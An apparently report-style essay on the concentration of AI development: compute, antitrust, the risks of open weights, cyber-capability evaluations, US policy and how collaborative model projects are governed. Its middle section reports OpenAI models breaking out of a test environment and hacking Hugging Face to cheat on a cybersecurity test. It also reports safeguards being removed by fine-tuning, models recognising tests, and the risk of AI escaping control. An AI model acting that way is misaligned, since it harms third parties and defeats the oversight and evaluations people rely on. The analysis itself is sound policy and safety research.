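The paper begins by comparing open AI with open-source software, which let volunteers compete with large companies because anyone with an ordinary computer could write and run a program. AI depends on what an earlier version of the paper, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), calls "specialized and costly resources currently pooled in the hands of a few" companies, although people often expect open AI to let volunteers compete in the same way.

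Compute is the most obvious of these resources. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just loading the model takes 20 chips. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so running it would take three servers, which cost about $420,000 a year to rent at $2 per chip-hour. A bank can afford that, but most university research groups can't. They will probably rent the model by the token from a hosting company, as they would rent Claude. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over three-quarters of the world's cloud computing, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

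Large companies also created the main software frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow. Both are free, and Meta has handed PyTorch to a foundation. But when outsiders build their models with a company's framework, the company can easily fit their work into its own products, and its new engineers already know its tools. The frameworks usually run on CUDA, Nvidia's own software for its chips. Widder, Whittaker and West add that good training data takes a great deal of human labour, much of it badly paid, and that few groups outside the companies can organise this labour.

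The companies also benefit from the unpaid work of volunteers, who find faults in an open model, adapt it to new uses and write tools for it. The developer can then adopt whatever succeeds. Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen by August 2026, according to Xu and colleagues. Alibaba paid for few, if any, of them. The developer also decides how most people will reach the model, because it or its partners own the cloud services and apps.

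Widder, Whittaker and West therefore distrust companies that praise openness when a government is considering new rules. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* supports their suspicion by noting that none of the letter's original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That is slightly too simple, since Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, and OpenAI itself signed later.

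Research since 2024 supports parts of their argument. Mozilla's survey of developers found that 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach a finished product. Developers named the cost of infrastructure as an obstacle more often than any other. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) looks at people who avoid the cloud by running small models on their own machines with a free program, llama.cpp. They depend less on the hyperscalers, but they still need somewhere to download models and a file format that the program can read, and a few organisations control both. The paper also describes how the work of preparing models for home computers is moving from volunteers to the companies that release the models.

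Other findings count against the strongest form of the argument. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues found that their share then fell sharply, while the share of developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 per cent to more than half. Downloads aren't the same as use or income, and DeepSeek and Alibaba may yet become as dominant as the American companies were. But openness allowed newcomers to displace the companies that once led the open market.

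New hosting companies have also grown. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Control of a framework has also proved less valuable than Widder, Whittaker and West feared. Meta created PyTorch but still fell behind two other companies.

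*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) falls between the two sides. It treats openness as a strategy of leading companies, but finds that their competition for leadership still benefits the businesses that use their models. That fits the events of 2026, when customers gained cheaper models and more choice while ownership of the chips changed little. The critics would be right about power if most of the income from open models went to the owners of chips and clouds. Moonshot's attempt to license K3 to Microsoft, Amazon and Google is an early indication. Outlook Business reports that it asked for up to 30 per cent of the revenue, which would leave the cloud companies with at least 70 per cent.

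### Competition law and rules for infrastructure

Widder, Whittaker and West want governments to use other tools alongside openness, including antitrust law, which forbids companies from abusing a dominant position or buying up their competition. An antitrust authority could block a cloud company's purchase of a promising laboratory, and could require the company to rent chips to outside developers on the same terms as to its own researchers. Anthropic and many smaller developers rent their compute from companies they compete with, a weakness that the rental rule would address and that no open model can fix.

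Regulators have studied these arrangements more than they have changed them. The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to hand over information without accusing them of wrongdoing. It used that power to produce reports on AI partnerships and cloud computing, which documented how developers depend on cloud companies for compute.

Antitrust lawsuits are slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the court did not order remedies until September 2025. One remedy applies to AI, barring Google from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app. But the case took nearly five years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed, and an authority that sued today's leading AI laboratory might win only after that laboratory had lost its lead. Antitrust law is better suited to chips and data centres, whose ownership changes more slowly than that of models.

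Rules can also have unintended effects, because companies respond to them. In Xu and colleagues' calculations, if a government required full openness, a developer that had kept its fee low to win long-term customers would no longer expect to keep them, so it would raise the fee. Fewer businesses might then adapt the model, and for a time everyone could be worse off. This danger can disappear if experience with one model carries over to the next, as it largely seems to in programming, where Woolf describes switching models as changing a setting. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) examines a related problem, which is that developers can choose to release models that fall just short of a regulator's definition of open source.

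The case for regulation would be much stronger if an authority could point to one rule that had lowered the price of compute or brought a new developer into the market. So far the fall in prices has come from competition. But competition has not reduced the hyperscalers' share of the chips, which grew between 2024 and 2025 while open models improved quickly.

Regulators can't judge a company's claims about a model if only that company can test them, so they also need independent researchers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that universities need enough compute, though not an unlimited amount, to check such claims and develop alternatives without relying on the companies they are evaluating. Grants could pay for that compute, but money spent on renting chips goes to the same cloud companies, and companies could stop donating computing time to the National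 AI Research Resource. A legal right to rent compute on fair terms would make such programmes more secure.

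## The case that wider access is more dangerous than concentration

Grants and fair rental terms for compute would let more organisations build capable AI. Some safety researchers expect that to make the world more dangerous. They would rather have a few closely supervised developers than many whose models anyone can download and alter.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Anton Korinek, a co-author, has also warned about concentration, so people can hold both worries at once.

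### Weights that nobody can recall

Seger and colleagues thought openness had brought large net benefits up to 2023. They worried that later models might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer ban a user, fix a weakness in every copy or withdraw the model. In June 2026, Anthropic could obey the US government by switching off Claude Fable 5 everywhere, which Moonshot could not have done with Kimi K3 after people had downloaded it.

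People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. During post-training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a little more training on the right examples reverses this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred training steps or fewer are enough to undo existing protections. Some open models comply without this extra training. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

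Openness tends to make ordinary software safer, because many people look for faults and the maintainers then release fixes. Seger and colleagues doubted that AI would benefit as much. Finding out why a model misbehaves takes a lot of time and computing, there may be no simple fix, and an attacker can keep using the old version. They expected the balance to shift towards attackers as models improved.

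Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends a milder form of the argument. In a July 2026 statement for the company, he calls harmless open-weight models a public good but says that models with dangerous abilities may carry more risk if they are open. His main example is biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from limits on open ones, but Amodei opposes a ban and wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, including Anthropic's.

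Closed models can do harm too. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* points out that attackers can breach them and that they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) describes how some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that July and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

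One of the few closely watched companies therefore caused the attack, and an open model helped the victim. But Uren points out that OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards for the test, which anyone can do to an open model, and he expects open models to be capable of similar attacks before long.

### What attackers gain

How dangerous an open model is depends partly on what attackers could do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call the danger it adds marginal risk. Suppose 1,000 criminals use a new open model to write fraudulent emails, and 950 of them would have sent equally good emails using a closed model or their own skill. The marginal risk comes from the other 50, plus any time and money the open model saved the 950.

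In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how much open models added to several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't measure this systematically. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* cites research that found no evidence of open-weight models being more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones, but this is weak reassurance when so few people have measured the difference.

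The best current evidence concerns hacking. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that closed models had reached that level six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models generally lag closed ones by less, about four months.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In one, models attempted 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the other, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company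 network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. Nobody was defending the network, so a real attack on a well-run company would be harder. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

An attacker with access to a closed model therefore has little reason to choose an open one for its ability. Open models attract attackers because they are cheap and nobody monitors them. A full attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

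The lag also gives defenders time to find and repair flaws with the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But a repair can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In such cases, a head start of half a year helps only if users receive the repair quickly.

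Attackers are already using open models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. It attributed the attacks' low cost largely to hacking software meant for security testers, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Russian hackers have also adapted and retrained open models instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

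Kapoor and colleagues' test has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. Applied to these attacks, it gives a mixed result:

| Step | Attacks with AI agents in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Criminals and state hackers use agents to search for weaknesses in organisations' systems |
| Estimate the risk without open models | Some attackers use closed models through illegal resellers, and the agents exploit only familiar weaknesses |
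| Examine existing defences | Good security practice would prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen |
| Find what open weights add | Lower cost and no monitoring, but the NCSC's figures do not separate open models from resold access |
| Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | The attacks are easy to detect for now, though future software may be stealthier |
| State the uncertainties | Open models may or may not soon match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026 |

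The NCSC judged that the agents gave a typical attacker no new capability, which suggests that they add only modest risk per attack. The total added risk could still be large if cheap models let many more people attack at once, since a company that neglected its security for years may have avoided a breach only because nobody had bothered to look for weaknesses.

The test can also understate danger that builds up over time. If evaluators compare each open model only with the previous one, every release may look harmless while the abilities available to criminals keep growing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that a comparison on release day does not show how much harm a model could do later, because users can train it further. Tests before release have also become less reliable because frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

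Biological risk is harder to judge because nobody can wait for a rise in attacks before acting. The fast-spreading virus Amodei fears could justify caution even if it is unlikely. But the argument applies only to models that help with the difficult parts of making a weapon, and most open models that universities and non-profits train are far behind the frontier.

### The American argument over restrictions

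In July 2024, the US Commerce Department saw no need yet to restrict open models (Fortune, 2024). Its telecommunications agency, NTIA, warned that even if the US restricted open models, the risks would persist unless other countries able to build them did the same. Two years later, most of the leading open models were Chinese.

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the question. Shortly afterward, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of large-scale distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were possible. Uren reports that the Chinese government was considering its own limits on exporting open models.

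American officials were accusing Moonshot mainly of copying, which is a separate issue from whether its models are dangerous. A ban on Chinese models might punish copying and would certainly protect American companies from competition, but it would do little about misuse because criminals would ignore it. Amodei made this point when he rejected a ban, although Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the July letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not favour a ban either. The government had enacted no blanket ban by 28 July, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*.

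In August the argument turned to whether government testing should cover open-weight models. President Trump had signed an order in June calling for voluntary government reviews of advanced models before their release. The reviews exempted open-weight models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told AI companies on 4 August that they might extend the reviews to open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, supported the extension. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warned that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and leave other countries to lead in open AI.

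The same test can still restrict open developers more than closed ones. A company whose closed model fails can add monitoring, restrict who uses it and release it anyway. The developer of an open model may have to retrain it or keep the weights secret. Supporters of testing can answer that this reflects a real difference in risk. They can also propose, as Amodei does, exempting less capable models built by start-ups and universities. A bigger problem is that an American test does not bind Z.ai or Moonshot. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and hopes China would agree to it, at least for biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

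### One project or several

Some people would want fewer developers even if nobody published weights. A company that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so more competitors could mean less safety work. A government can also inspect five laboratories more thoroughly than fifty, since few inspectors understand frontier models well enough.

More developers also means more chances for somebody to make a disastrous mistake. If each of n developers had an independent probability p of building a system that escapes human control, the probability that at least one does so would be

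1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 5 per cent with one developer and about 23 per cent with five. Real developers are not independent, because they hire from the same small group of people and use similar methods. They might all make the same mistake, in which case cutting their number would reduce the risk much less. A sole developer's own risk could also rise above 5 per cent if no rivals were checking its work, and at about 23 per cent it would be as dangerous as the five independent developers combined.

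Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the extreme case, in which Western countries merge all their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. A single project would end most of the rivalry between Western developers. Pooling their compute might also increase their lead over China, leaving time to pause before an especially dangerous step. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a large Western bureaucracy might work more slowly than competing companies, so the race with China, which matters most, could become more intense.

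The effect on security is just as uncertain. The single project would have fewer systems to protect and could call on the government's best security experts, but spies would try harder to break in. Forethought also notes that governments could help or require several projects to protect themselves.

Rival developers provide a check that is difficult to replace, because their engineers can recognise a false claim about a model's safety and have a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell access to their best models instead of keeping them to themselves. A single project would face neither pressure, and it would work closely with the government, so fewer independent people could resist an attempt to use AI to seize power.

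Laws could create some substitutes, such as requiring the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access, or limiting what it may do with its money. Forethought doubts that such rules would survive once the project had become very powerful, because officials can cancel a rule more easily than create a rival. It concludes that centralising is probably harmful on balance, but stresses its uncertainty. Its later work, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), looks at how governments might share such a project.

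These objections apply less to a handful of closely inspected companies, which could still watch one another. The race argument also applies to some alternatives to concentration more than others. A European laboratory that tried to match OpenAI would add a competitor at the frontier, but EleutherAI and the Swiss consortium probably don't make OpenAI hurry, since their models don't threaten its sales.

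### Delays, vetted access and filtered data

A developer can release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Z.ai did this briefly with GLM-5.3. The company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws, and in August 2026 it held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners worked with it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Two weeks is little time to repair so many, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used the weights after release.

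Vetted access avoids that problem. The developer keeps the weights on its own machines but lets approved researchers examine the model, in some cases more deeply than ordinary customers can. Seger and colleagues saw this as a way to keep many of the benefits of openness. But a company can turn away critics or end their access, as happened to the academics who had helped Google with Baldur. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, but only if the company gave it that authority or a law required the company to do so.

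A third method is to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. EleutherAI and AISI tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full data and others on data from which they had removed documents that might teach dangerous biology.

The first stage of their filter searches each document for words that often appear in texts about dangerous biology, and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90 per cent of documents pass. A small language model then sorts the rest into documents to keep and documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training and took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. A stricter version skips the second stage and removes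 every document the word search caught, which was 8.4 per cent of the pre-training documents.

To simulate an attack, the team then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filtering had removed. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best existing safeguards. The filtering did not measurably harm their other abilities.

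This is the most encouraging result for people who want to publish weights safely, but a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a web search. None of the defences in the experiment withstood an attacker who combined extra training with such a search. The models were also small, and the team tested them with exam-style biology questions, which are only a proxy for the knowledge a weapon-maker needs. Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

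Only a developer that does its own pre-training can filter the data this way. A university that adapts Qwen has to accept whatever Alibaba's model has already learned. Public money for pre-training could therefore pay for safer open models as well as more independent ones.

### Public money without public weights

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed a network of publicly funded non-profit laboratories in several democratic countries as an alternative to both a single project and unrestricted release. The laboratories, described in his 2023 *Journal of Democracy* essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, would study how to make advanced AI safe and how to defend against dangerous systems that others might build. If one laboratory failed or someone tried to misuse it, the others could continue the work. They would all keep dangerous results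 out of public view.

The network would need a great deal of compute, because a defence that works against a small model may fail against a frontier one. Each additional laboratory with a copy of the weights would give thieves another place to steal them. Bengio founded a non-profit safety laboratory, LawZero, in 2025, but a network would need several governments to fund more such laboratories and agree on what to share.

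His proposal separates three decisions that people often treat as one: who runs a project, who pays for it and what it publishes. Existing and proposed projects combine them in many ways:

| Project | Who runs it | Who pays | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | One company | Investors and customers | Paid access |
| Kimi K3 | One company | Investors and customers | Weights |
| Apertus | Two universities and a supercomputing centre | The Swiss public | Weights, data and code |
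| European laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations | Member governments | Mostly governments | Weights at first, then only access to the most capable models |
| Bengio's network | Several non-profit laboratories | Governments | Results that are safe to share |

A collaborative programme can therefore spread control of AI without giving everyone its weights. But it would lose much of what made EleutherAI useful, because people outside the programme could not check its work or build on it freely. The loss would be smaller if the programme kept only its most dangerous models closed. It could publish models the size of Pythia in full and keep a frontier model on secure machines, where researchers from all its member institutions could study it.

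## How open and collaborative programmes are organised

A programme with many members can still leave its main decisions to one of them. Asking who sets the goals, controls the computers, admits new people and settles disagreements helps show who is in charge.

In one of the first systematic comparisons, Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that had released language models. The researchers started from a list of 250 popular models on Hugging Face. The list contained no community-driven projects, so they added several they already knew. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered how people worked together, why they took part and how their projects made decisions.

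### Five kinds of project

The projects fell into five types:

| Type | Examples | Who decides | How outsiders take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | Company staff | Mostly by adapting the model after release |
| One research institute | OLMo in the United States, SEA-LION in Singapore | The institute, with some influence from partners and donors | Through partnerships, often with a contract |
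| Several institutes | OpenGPT-X in Germany | Partners, in roles that a grant agreement fixes | Mostly after release |
| Community backed by a non-profit | EleutherAI's Pythia, SpeakLeash's Bielik, Aya | A core team on the most important matters | By joining or leading parts of the work |
| Community backed by a company | BigScience's BLOOM | Working groups, but the company can have the final say | By joining a working group |

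The categories can overlap. Cohere for AI (now Cohere Labs) ran Aya, a project to build models for 101 languages. The laboratory is the non-profit arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, so Aya could arguably belong in the last row.

Linåker and colleagues interviewed the people who ran the projects, not the volunteers or users, who might have described the same decisions differently. Most of the projects were successful and well known, so the study provides little evidence about why others fail. One of its four authors works at Hugging Face, which led two of the projects. The interviews are good evidence of how the arrangements differ, but they can't show which arrangement works best.

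### BigScience's volunteers and their sponsor

BigScience went furthest in trying to let a large community govern itself. In July 2022 it released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. The project began when an administrator of France's Jean Zay supercomputer invited Hugging Face to stress-test the machine. Hugging Face and the public bodies behind Jean Zay soon decided to train a very large language model, and a successful application for computing time followed. Most volunteers therefore joined after the project's main goal had been set.

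Hugging Face first invited 200 to 300 people and then opened registration to others. More than 1,200 people registered, according to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper describing the model. In *BigScience* (2022), Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work to 365 of them. Many of the rest may have joined discussions or helped in ways that left no record.

The project started with ten proposed working groups and ended with thirty, because members could create new ones. Some groups designed the model or ran the training, while others chose data, wrote tests or studied the law. Before making a decision, a group was supposed to address the concerns of anyone who had relevant expertise or would be directly affected. Members did most of this in writing so that people in different time zones could take part. The groups' chairs also held a joint call every two weeks.

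When the project wrote its ethical charter, discussions about values became emotional, and few people joined in until there was a draft to react to. The project adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached members who had no time for long debates but gave them less room to argue over individual points.

Reaching consensus was harder when the work had a deadline. Ideally, BigScience would have agreed on rules for handling data, then found sources, then cleaned and analysed the text. But Jean Zay was available only for a limited time, so the groups had to do much of this at once. When they struggled to decide in time, Hugging Face often assigned staff to solve the problem. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked there, say it is far from certain that the project would have achieved what it did without this help.

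Hugging Face played a large part in BigScience. Linåker and colleagues report that between 12 and 45 people worked on the project full-time, and that most of the company's employees took part in some way. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientific officer had the final say on decisions.

A headcount can hide this imbalance. If 30 people each worked 40 hours a week, the other 335 traceable contributors would each have had to give about three and a half hours every week to match their combined 1,200 hours. Volunteers with jobs elsewhere may manage that for a month but struggle to sustain it for the almost year and a half that BigScience lasted.

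The project's legal form also gave Hugging Face power. BigScience considered setting up its own organisation but decided this would take too long. Staying informal let company employees join without seeking approval from several layers of management. But it also meant BigScience could not pay contributors or cover costs such as data licences, and some companies' legal departments were reluctant to let staff join something so loosely defined. Without an organisation of their own, the volunteers depended on Hugging Face to hire staff and negotiate with the supercomputing centre.

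### Control in the other projects

EleutherAI's rules vary with the type of work. Its staff control two widely used pieces of software: GPT-NeoX, which trains language models, and the LM Evaluation Harness, which runs the same tests on many models. Thousands of people rely on the Harness, and a careless change could break their work or make new test results impossible to compare with old ones, so staff listen to suggestions but make the final decision.

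Members have more freedom in other projects. Phang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that someone would usually try an idea alone, recruit volunteers if it looked promising, and then ask for a share of EleutherAI's computing power. More recently, staff have sometimes asked people to lead projects they proposed that staff had no time to run. Newcomers can therefore gain authority, but whoever grants the computing time can still stop a project that needs a lot of it, even if a volunteer leads the project.

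SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, divides the work more sharply between its founders and its online community. The founders make the critical decisions about training Bielik, a family of Polish models built on Mistral's models. The community has about 3,500 mostly passive members and 100 active ones. Members have built tools for collecting and checking data, and a public survey on toxic language has received more than 60,000 responses. The foundation's interviewee thought involving 300 people in the training would be very inefficient, and said Poland had few experts at the necessary level. Cyfronet, a Polish supercomputing centre, provided the computing power. It needed to test a new computer and offered the foundation time on it.

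Cohere for AI started the Aya project, which attracted over 3,000 contributors, and set its structure, pace and deadlines. Contributors chose how much to do and could take on leading roles. Organisers often held the same meeting in four time zones, and some language leaders preferred WhatsApp to the project's main chat service. Cohere for AI's interviewee said that people who spoke neglected languages were especially keen to help because they knew how poorly existing models worked for them.

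It is harder to join AI Singapore, a government-funded programme at the National University of Singapore that builds the SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages. Most outside contributions require a contract that sets out what each partner will provide. These contracts take time, but they protect the university and make responsibilities clear. Many partners have contributed far more than they promised.

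OpenGPT-X settled most of its organisation before the work began. A researcher at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German applied research institute, and his supervisor started the grant proposal in 2021 because they wanted to build an open, reproducible version of GPT-3. The German economics ministry funded the project, which had ten partners from research, business and the media. Fraunhofer IAIS led it, and the grant agreement assigned each partner specific tasks. The Technical University of Dresden, for example, handled evaluation and the procedures for saving checkpoints.

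The resulting model, Teuken-7B, works in all 24 official EU languages but has only 7 billion parameters, while GPT-3 has 25 times as many. Training it took 800,000 GPU-hours, or about a month on 1,000 chips, and experiments took additional GPU time. An agreement like this protects partners more than BigScience's volunteers were protected, because a sponsor can't simply take over their tasks. But it is also harder to change as the field develops, and people outside the ten organisations had little influence on the model before its release.

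### Why outsiders rarely help with pre-training

All these projects find it easier to share some kinds of work than others:

| Kind of work | What outsiders have done | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Written questions and answers for Aya about local history, literature and recipes | Copyright, and long hours of tedious work |
| Evaluation | Found digitised exam questions from their own countries | Need for fluent speakers or subject experts |
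| Training software | Added a form of reinforcement learning to GPT-NeoX | Rare skills and a great deal of unpaid work |
| Pre-training | Given expert advice or lent machines | Scarce chips, secrecy and close coordination |
| Reuse | Adapted Llama to 20 African languages | Licence terms and the cost of further training |

The work of building datasets and evaluations divides easily into small pieces. If 300 people each write 100 questions, the project gets 30,000 questions, and an editor can remove the bad ones without affecting the rest. Contributors can work at any hour and don't need expensive machines. They may also know things that the core team does not, such as which Polish expressions are offensive.

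Pre-training is one long calculation, and every part of it affects the others. A team can't let 300 people each choose a different learning rate, the setting that controls how far the parameters move at each step. A change to the data may require new experiments on smaller models, and a programming mistake can waste weeks of computing. Outsiders would also need access to secure servers. The interviewee from the Allen Institute told Linåker and colleagues that his team has to plan collaborations before a project starts, because collaborations change which experiments the team runs.

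Competition is another obstacle because it leads companies and institutes to guard their training methods. Even developers who will discuss these methods informally find formal collaboration much harder to arrange. Post-training is cheaper, but most teams keep it internal too. Hugging Face made a small exception with SmolLM by giving unfinished versions to start-ups, which tested them and suggested abilities to add.

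Publishing code doesn't guarantee that others will build on it. The National Library of Norway released everything behind its speech-recognition model, but the library's interviewee knew of only two to four people who had built on the code. The library had neither the staff nor the mandate to turn it into a general tool. Licensing can also prevent reuse. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group could not obtain a licence for Llama because he was in mainland China.

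This division of labour can also be unfair. The Norwegian interviewee said that everybody wants to train models and "nobody wants to do the data work". Projects that leave data to volunteers and training to staff give the volunteers the duller work and less of the expertise that leads to jobs. The gap is wider when a project can't pay. Masakhane's interviewee recommended asking contributors how they want to be paid or recognised. Masakhane now plans to employ someone to manage its volunteers, because unpaid organisers leave.

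### Marin's public experiments

Marin tries to make public the research behind a trained model. It began at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models and later joined the research organisation Open Athena. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes it as an "open lab" that shares its experiments, methods and training logs as well as its code and data.

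Marin borrows its method from open-source software and invites anyone who shares its aims to take part. It records all its experiments as issues, which are public discussion pages on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone who wants to try a new training method or data set describes the experiment in an issue, then writes it as code and submits a pull request, which asks the project to accept the change. Other people can review the code and suggest corrections. The results are public even when the idea fails.

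Outsiders can see which ideas Marin tried and rejected, and can comment while there is still time to change course. During the training of a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, repeatedly jumped upwards. According to Marin's account of the run, some outsiders thought the model was doomed, while others were less sure or found the jumps acceptable. The team still had to choose between these opinions.

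Marin improvised much of its early training. It decided on the training phases of its 8-billion-parameter model along the way, extending the run when it got more computing time and starting a final phase on better data when time ran short. By 2026 the team was publishing predictions before training its larger models, so that anyone could check whether it understood its own methods.

The newer models use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only some of the parameters for each token and so saves computing:

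| Model | Parameters | Active for each token | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | 8 billion | All | Released in May 2025 after training on 12.75 trillion tokens |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | All | Training began in June 2025 |
| Marin MoE V1 | 129 billion | 16 billion | Finished within 1 per cent of the predicted loss |
| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | Nearly ready for release in September 2026 |
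| Marin 535B | 535 billion | 23 billion | Finished pre-training on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026 |

Marin's 8-billion-parameter model beat the same-sized base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 14 of 19 tests, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) describes Delphi, a series of smaller models for studying how performance changes with size. Marin used them to predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2 per cent.

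Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena called the model's training run the largest open, live run in history and expected it to finish on 1 December. It finished almost four weeks early. Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) describes the evidence behind each part of the design and the judgement calls that the experiments did not settle.

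Marin has shown that a team can pre-train models in public at a much larger scale than BigScience did. It is less clear that outsiders do much of the work. On most days, one person looked after the 32-billion-parameter run, and Marin's full-time staff have since grown from one to ten. Anyone can propose an experiment, but running it at full size requires access to thousands of chips. Marin's largest models have depended on a small number of donors. Google supplied the chips for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the charitable foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife Lori gave the computing time for the largest.

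### What academic and industrial partners agree on

When companies and universities work together, they usually need a contract to settle matters that a volunteer project can leave vague: who will own the results, who may publish them, who may see confidential data and who decides what to study.

The European Commission's model grant agreement for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, distinguishes between "background", which partners bring to a project, and "results", which they produce during it. Partners own the results they produce, and own them jointly if their contributions can't be separated. Each partner must let the others use its results free of charge if they need them for their own part of the project.

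Suppose a university brings cleaned text and a company brings training software, and the company's engineers use both to train a model. The text and the software are background, so they still belong to the partners who brought them. The model's weights are a result, and because the company produced them, it would normally own them. The university could use the weights for its tasks in the project but would have no automatic right to release them. Partners who want to publish a fully open model therefore need to agree to do so before training starts, when nobody yet knows how valuable the model will be.

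Publication rules have to balance researchers' need to publish against companies' wish to protect patents and trade secrets. Under the Horizon Europe agreement, a partner that wants to publish its results normally gives the others 15 days' notice, which is a fairly short delay. Another partner can object if it shows that publication would significantly harm its legitimate interests, and the results can't then be published until those interests are protected. However, a company may be satisfied with a paper that describes a model without its data or training code, which would leave other researchers unable to check the work.

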